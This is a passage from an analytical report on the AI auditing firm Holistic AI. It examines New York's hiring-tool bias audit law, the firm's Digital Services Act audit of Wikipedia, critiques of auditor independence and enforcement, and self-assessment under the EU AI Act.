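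The founders' 2024 framework paper places this law at access Level 4, where an auditor also sees real outcomes, but Level 3 is enough by the paper's own definitions. An impact ratio needs only each candidate's group and the tool's decision, not Level 4 outcomes such as whether the people the tool favoured turned out to be good employees. Filippi and colleagues make the same point when they choose measures that work without "true labels". The framework paper may count the hiring decision itself as an outcome, or it may assume a fuller audit than the law requires.

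The difference matters because an auditor at Level 3 can't tell whether the tool works. Parity, another auditing firm, told the city that a tool guessing at random would look fair. It also described a tool that is fair to nurses but discriminates against engineers, and said that combining the results for both jobs could hide the discrimination.

### Who pays the auditor

Auditors are paid by the companies they audit, and a company that dislikes one auditor's results can hire another the next year. This raises the worry of "audit-washing", in which an audit makes a system look safe without having tested it properly. Holistic AI's own marketing illustrates the incentive. Bryq, a hiring-test vendor, says in *Ethical AI* that it commissioned Holistic AI to audit it. Holistic AI's case study presents the audit as a way for Bryq to gain a competitive advantage and improve its reputation, neither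 of which a bad result would have done.

The law requires the auditor to be independent. The first draft of the rules would have let an employer's own staff do the audit if they had not worked on the tool. Hilliard (2023) reports in *Key Takeaways*, an account of the second public hearing on the rules, that the city closed this loophole. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. In practice the audit fee doesn't count as a financial interest, since vendors like Bryq openly commission their own audits.

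Some businesses thought even this too strict. In *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), the US Chamber of Commerce asked the city to restore the first draft's definition, arguing that outside auditors cost more and that no universal standard or certificate shows whether they are any good. The second point is fair, but it supports licensing auditors more than it supports letting employers audit themselves. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, asked the city to set professional standards for auditors.

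Holistic AI's answer covers only part of the objection. Hilliard writes that auditors must be independent third parties and reports "overwhelming support" for this at the city's hearing. That requirement addresses who employs the auditor, but not who chooses and pays it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, go further, although they work for a rival auditor, Eticas, and have the same incentives. They note that auditors depend on data from the company they audit, and propose that regulators thoroughly re-examine a small random sample of audited systems. A vendor that supplied flattering data would then run some risk of being caught.

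In 2023 the company's platform was for conducting independent audits. Its current product page, *NYC Local Law 144*, offers software that lets an employer upload its data, run the analysis and produce the documents. The page includes the note "You may still need a third-party auditor to sign off." An employer that does all this itself definitely needs one, because the city bars any business that uses or develops a tool from auditing it. Still, the new arrangement separates the roles more clearly than the old one did, provided that the outside auditor checks the data and doesn't just approve what the software produced.

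### What the published audits show

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits under the law and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, from July 2023 to early November 2024. Holistic AI wrote 20% of the reports, tied with DCI Consulting Group for the most of any auditor. The team found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

Fifty-three percent of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so auditors do publish unwelcome numbers. All of the low ratios involved race or combinations of race and sex. Candidates can learn very little from some of the other audits. One auditor invented applicants' scores with a random number generator, and other audits used pooled data from several employers, so readers couldn't tell how any one employer's candidates had fared.

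Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. If the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women also included 20 applicants of unknown sex, the audit would still report an impact ratio of 0.8 for women. But if all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120 and their ratio would be 0.67. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.

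When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits, they found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the team assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. On its current page, Holistic AI promises to "record and remove" missing data points. This satisfies the law if the employer publishes the count, but it doesn't give readers a range of possible ratios.

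### Weak enforcement

The small number of audits doesn't prove that employers are breaking the law. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, stress that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company is ignoring the law, has decided it is exempt or doesn't use such a tool. An employer that expects a bad result has a reason to decide it is exempt.

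The city has done little to enforce the law. When Gerchick and colleagues published in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action. That December the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" after reviewing the two years to June 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test complaints about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

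Employers' penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day would add up quickly if the city imposed them. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It will train staff to handle complaints and, where appropriate, interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools.

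## European law: the audit of Wikipedia and the AI Act

New York requires auditors to calculate a few ratios for one kind of tool. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a much broader audit, in which the auditor judges whether a whole online platform obeys the law. Holistic AI did one for Wikipedia in 2024. The EU's AI Act instead lets most companies assess their own systems.

### The yearly audit

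The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that reach more than 45 million people in the EU each month, about a tenth of the population. Under Article 37, each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gives an opinion on each obligation. "Positive" means that the platform complied, "positive with comments" that it complied but should improve something, and "negative" that it did not comply. An auditor without enough evidence may decline to give an opinion.

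A single negative opinion makes the overall result negative, so most platforms fail. In the second round of audits, 19 of 23 had a negative overall result, though only 6% of the individual opinions were negative, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). When a result is less than positive, the platform must publish a reply to the auditor's recommendations, but it can reject them if it gives reasons.

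Article 37 also limits what else an auditor may sell to the platform. The auditor must not have provided other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to provide any in the 12 months after. The fee can't depend on the result, and nobody may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules go further than New York's, although the platform still chooses and pays its auditor.

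The limit on other services matters for Holistic AI because it also sells compliance software. If the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, had bought a DSA compliance tool from the company in the months before the audit, Holistic AI would probably have broken the rule. There is no sign that this happened, but the company's publicity blurs the roles of auditor and adviser. In Holistic AI's case study, *Auditing Wikipedia Under the Digital Services Act*, the Foundation's lawyer Jacob Rogers thanks the company for making it possible "to complete our audit ahead of schedule". That is unobjectionable, but on a sales page, *Independent Audit under the Digital Services Act*, the company quotes Rogers as saying that it "helped us meet DSA requirements ahead of schedule", which is an adviser's job.

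This was the first independent audit of Wikipedia under the DSA, as the case study says. The sales page also calls it "the first independent audit" under the DSA, but nineteen platforms and search engines published reports in that round.

### What Holistic AI examined

Wikipedia is the only non-profit, community-governed platform that the European Commission has designated as very large. Nearly 260,000 volunteers write and moderate it, while the Wikimedia Foundation hosts the site, sets basic rules of conduct and rarely intervenes in the content. The Commission addressed its decision to the Foundation, so Holistic AI audited only the Foundation's own actions, not the volunteers'.

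The audit's scope follows from the law. Volunteers do most of the work of removing false or illegal material. Within that scope, Holistic AI could check whether the Foundation gave them suitable rules, training and tools, but not how well the volunteers use them.

*Policies and risk-mitigation measures on election disinformation by Wikipedia* (Fahy, Trogrlić and colleagues, 2025) is the best outside account of the part of the audit on "systemic risks", which are risks to society at large, such as harm to elections or fundamental rights. Article 34 of the DSA requires platforms to assess these risks, and Article 35 requires them to reduce them. The Foundation had identified 11 such risks, and Holistic AI's opinion on its compliance with both articles was positive with comments.

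One of the 11 risks was disinformation about elections. Holistic AI agreed that it was systemic and said it had grown because the audit covered a busy election season, anyone can edit Wikipedia, and readers may trust an encyclopedia entry more than a post on social media, which would make a successful lie more harmful.

The Foundation's countermeasures included a disinformation response team, an online course for volunteers and a round-the-clock channel for reporting bomb threats against polling stations. Holistic AI judged the measures against disinformation reasonable, proportionate and effective. An auditor can use documents and interviews to judge whether the design of such measures is reasonable and proportionate, but effectiveness is harder to establish. An auditor could test it by planting harmless errors on a test copy of the site, or by measuring how long a sample of past false edits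 survived. Fahy and colleagues mention no such test. They cite the Foundation's own finding that no large-scale disinformation appeared on Wikipedia during the 2024 European elections, which is consistent with effective measures but also with a lack of serious attempts.

### What the Foundation accepted and declined

The clearest failing was in the terms of use, which the DSA requires in the official languages of every member state. Translations were missing for Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Greece, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Romania, as Bri, HaeB and colleagues report in *Responsibilities and liabilities as a "Very Large Online Platform"*, an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, *The Signpost*. Holistic AI also wanted the Foundation to control the translations itself, in case volunteers accidentally changed the meaning.

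Holistic AI judged the missing languages to be non-compliance, but not material. This seems lenient, since the eight countries include two of the EU's largest and the requirement is easy to check. Gaps in terms and conditions were among the most common reasons for negative opinions on other platforms that year, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025). Those gaps may have been worse than Wikipedia's, but Wikipedia was the only one of the 19 with no negative opinions.

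The Foundation's replies to the main recommendations were mixed:

| Holistic AI's recommendation | The Foundation's reply |
|---|---|
| Write separate terms of use for the EU, without references to foreign law | It would make the existing terms "less US-centric" and contact details easier to find |
| Say more about how risks differ by region and language | It added an analysis of smaller language communities to its next risk assessment |
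| Follow the EU's code of practice on disinformation, and take part if applicable | Its legal staff would monitor the code, which it had not signed |

Bri and colleagues read the first reply as a rebuff, and it stops well short of separate terms. The second reply led to a real change. The Foundation acknowledged that Wikipedias with fewer editors are more vulnerable to disinformation because fewer people check the pages. It cited a 2021 report on the Croatian edition as a known case in the EU.

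The third reply has become more important since. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that the code became part of the DSA's framework in 2025 and that, from the third round of audits onwards, auditors have to check the platforms that signed it. Signing would therefore give the Foundation more obligations and a larger audit. In Le Taurillon's *Wikipedia and the Digital Services Act*, Rogers already describes the burden on a non-profit as substantial.

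Holistic AI also asked the Foundation to state how and when it would carry out each measure, and how the measure would reduce the risk. Without that information, next year's auditor can't easily tell whether the Foundation has kept its promises.

### Was it a good audit?

Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* contains the harshest general criticism of the first round. Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, produced 17 of the 19 reports. Holznagel read most of the 19 but drew his main examples from EY's audits of Facebook and YouTube. Some of his five complaints apply to Holistic AI's audit more than others.

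He objects first that auditors skipped the obligations the Commission was already investigating. EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, saying the Commission might have evidence EY had not seen. Holistic AI didn't face this problem. In November 2024, Wikipedia was the only platform in the first group that had not received even a request for information from the Commission, according to Dimi and Michele of Wikimedia Europe, which lobbies for the Wikimedia projects.

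Another complaint is that auditors wouldn't interpret the law. The DSA is full of words such as "promptly" and "frequently", and EY left Facebook to define them. Facebook decided, for example, that seven infringements in a year count as posting illegal content "frequently". An auditor who accepts the client's definition is checking whether the client obeys its own rules. Holistic AI seems to have done better. It told the Foundation that separate EU terms would fit Article 14 more closely, a legal interpretation the Foundation evidently did not share.

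Holznagel also found that most auditors checked how a platform had assessed its systemic risks, but not whether its conclusions were right. Holistic AI, however, discussed the substance of the election risk and explained why it agreed. Holznagel also complained about testing, and the published evidence on that is weaker. It describes policies, teams and training, but includes little about how they worked in practice.

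The last complaint concerns algorithms. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all said they gave no assurance on the design or operation of their clients' algorithmic systems. Holznagel calls this a "white flag", because the systems that recommend posts and videos are a main source of the risks the DSA was meant to reduce. Wikipedia has no advertising and doesn't depend on a personalised feed, so it has less to test. It does use bots that undo obvious vandalism and software that scores edits so that volunteers know which to check first. A firm that specialises in algorithms could have measured how many good edits these tools wrongly flag, and whether they work as well in Croatian as in English. However, some of the tools belong to volunteers and were outside the audit's scope.

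KPMG compared all 19 reports and found that 17 used ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. It criticised the other two, on Wikipedia and X (formerly Twitter), because it could not tell which standard their auditors had applied. KPMG audited TikTok and AliExpress in that round, so it competes with Holistic AI and benefits if accountants' standards become the norm. The criticism is still fair, because readers need to know how much evidence an auditor required before giving a positive opinion.

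But following the standard, ISAE 3000, didn't make an audit demanding. The auditors who declined to assess algorithms used it, while the consultancy FTI, which wrote the most critical report of the round, on X, did not. FTI gave negative opinions on X's handling of systemic risks even though the Commission was investigating the same subject. X refused to carry out the recommendations and hired another auditor, BDO, which then withheld its opinion on the matters under investigation (Albert 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). The DSA allows companies to change auditors, and this is about the clearest example so far of a company replacing an inconvenient one.

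### The second round

According to Albert, only X and AliExpress changed auditors in the second round, which implies that Holistic AI audited Wikipedia again. In that round, Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any platform, 23% by KPMG's count.

That figure probably exaggerates the change. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, while most other auditors gave one for each obligation within an article. To compare them, KPMG applied the auditor's opinion on each article to every obligation in it. Article 16, on reporting illegal content, contains six obligations in KPMG's list, so one negative opinion there would count as six. But this method only multiplies existing negative opinions, so the auditor must have failed Wikipedia on at least one article.

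The Foundation may have complied less well in the second year, or the auditor may have become stricter about faults it had let pass in the first. Either way, the result counts against the suspicion that Holistic AI tells paying clients what they want to hear. Platforms published their third round of reports in late 2026, as Scott and Jahangir note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026).

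### More than process access

The founders' 2024 framework paper classes DSA audits as Level 1, where the auditor sees only how a system was developed, but the law gives auditors far more access. Article 37 of the DSA entitles them to all relevant data. According to the DSA's recitals, which explain its purpose, this includes data on algorithmic systems. Under the Commission's detailed rules of October 2023, auditors must analyse the evidence themselves, including evidence about algorithms, and must run tests if they still have reasonable doubts.

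Some auditors have used these powers. EY inspected the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender system. This went well beyond Level 1, but EY did it only to confirm that YouTube had described the main parameters correctly. The paper's classification is therefore wrong about the law but close to how many auditors worked in the first round. The mistake is odd because the authors' company was about to publish its own DSA audit. An auditor that believes the law offers only process access might not ask for more.

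The gap between the law and practice will soon matter more. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. OpenAI will therefore also need a yearly audit, and an auditor who gave no opinion on ChatGPT's algorithms would leave out most of the product.

### Self-assessment under the AI Act

The AI Act sorts systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, including software for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Chatbots and some other systems must meet lighter transparency rules, and most AI faces no new requirements.

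Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. For most of the uses the Act lists, the provider does this itself. An outside body has to take part mainly for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, and for biometric systems, such as face recognition, if the provider of the biometric system hasn't fully applied the EU's official technical standards.

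So a hiring tool needs an independent auditor in New York but not in the EU. The European assessment covers much more than New York's impact ratios, but the vendor carries it out, and applicants have to trust the result. They also see less of it than the public sees of a DSA audit, whose report is published apart from confidential passages. A provider under the AI Act keeps its technical documentation for the authorities and publishes only a short entry in an EU database.

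The provider also first judges whether its own system is high-risk, which can be difficult. Holistic AI's sample inventory marks an insurer's claims agent "High". The Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but doesn't mention claims handling, so an insurer could reasonably argue for a lower class.

The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, took effect in August 2025. The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to make digital law cheaper to follow. Under the proposal, the rules would apply to listed uses such as hiring from December 2027 at the latest, and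 to AI in regulated products from August 2028. The package does not change the DSA.

The founders have published little about the Act under their own names. Kazim and several co-authors commented on the Commission's 2021 proposal and on the compromise text that the presidency of the Council, which represents national governments, circulated later that year. Governments were then still negotiating the definition of AI and the list of high-risk uses, and ChatGPT was a year from release, so those comments are a poor guide to what either founder thinks of the final law or of delaying it.

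Their framework paper offers some indirect evidence, since it pairs self-driving vehicles with internal auditing, which is closer to the AI Act's approach than to the DSA's. Holistic AI is firmer in its marketing. Its blog post *The EU's Digital Services Act* is subtitled "The Need for Independent Third-Party AI Audits", but neither founder signed it as a personal view.

Holistic AI can make money from both laws, by carrying out compulsory outside audits and by selling software for self-assessment. A delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules would hurt the company more than the choice between outside audits and self-assessment, because customers would have less reason to buy now.
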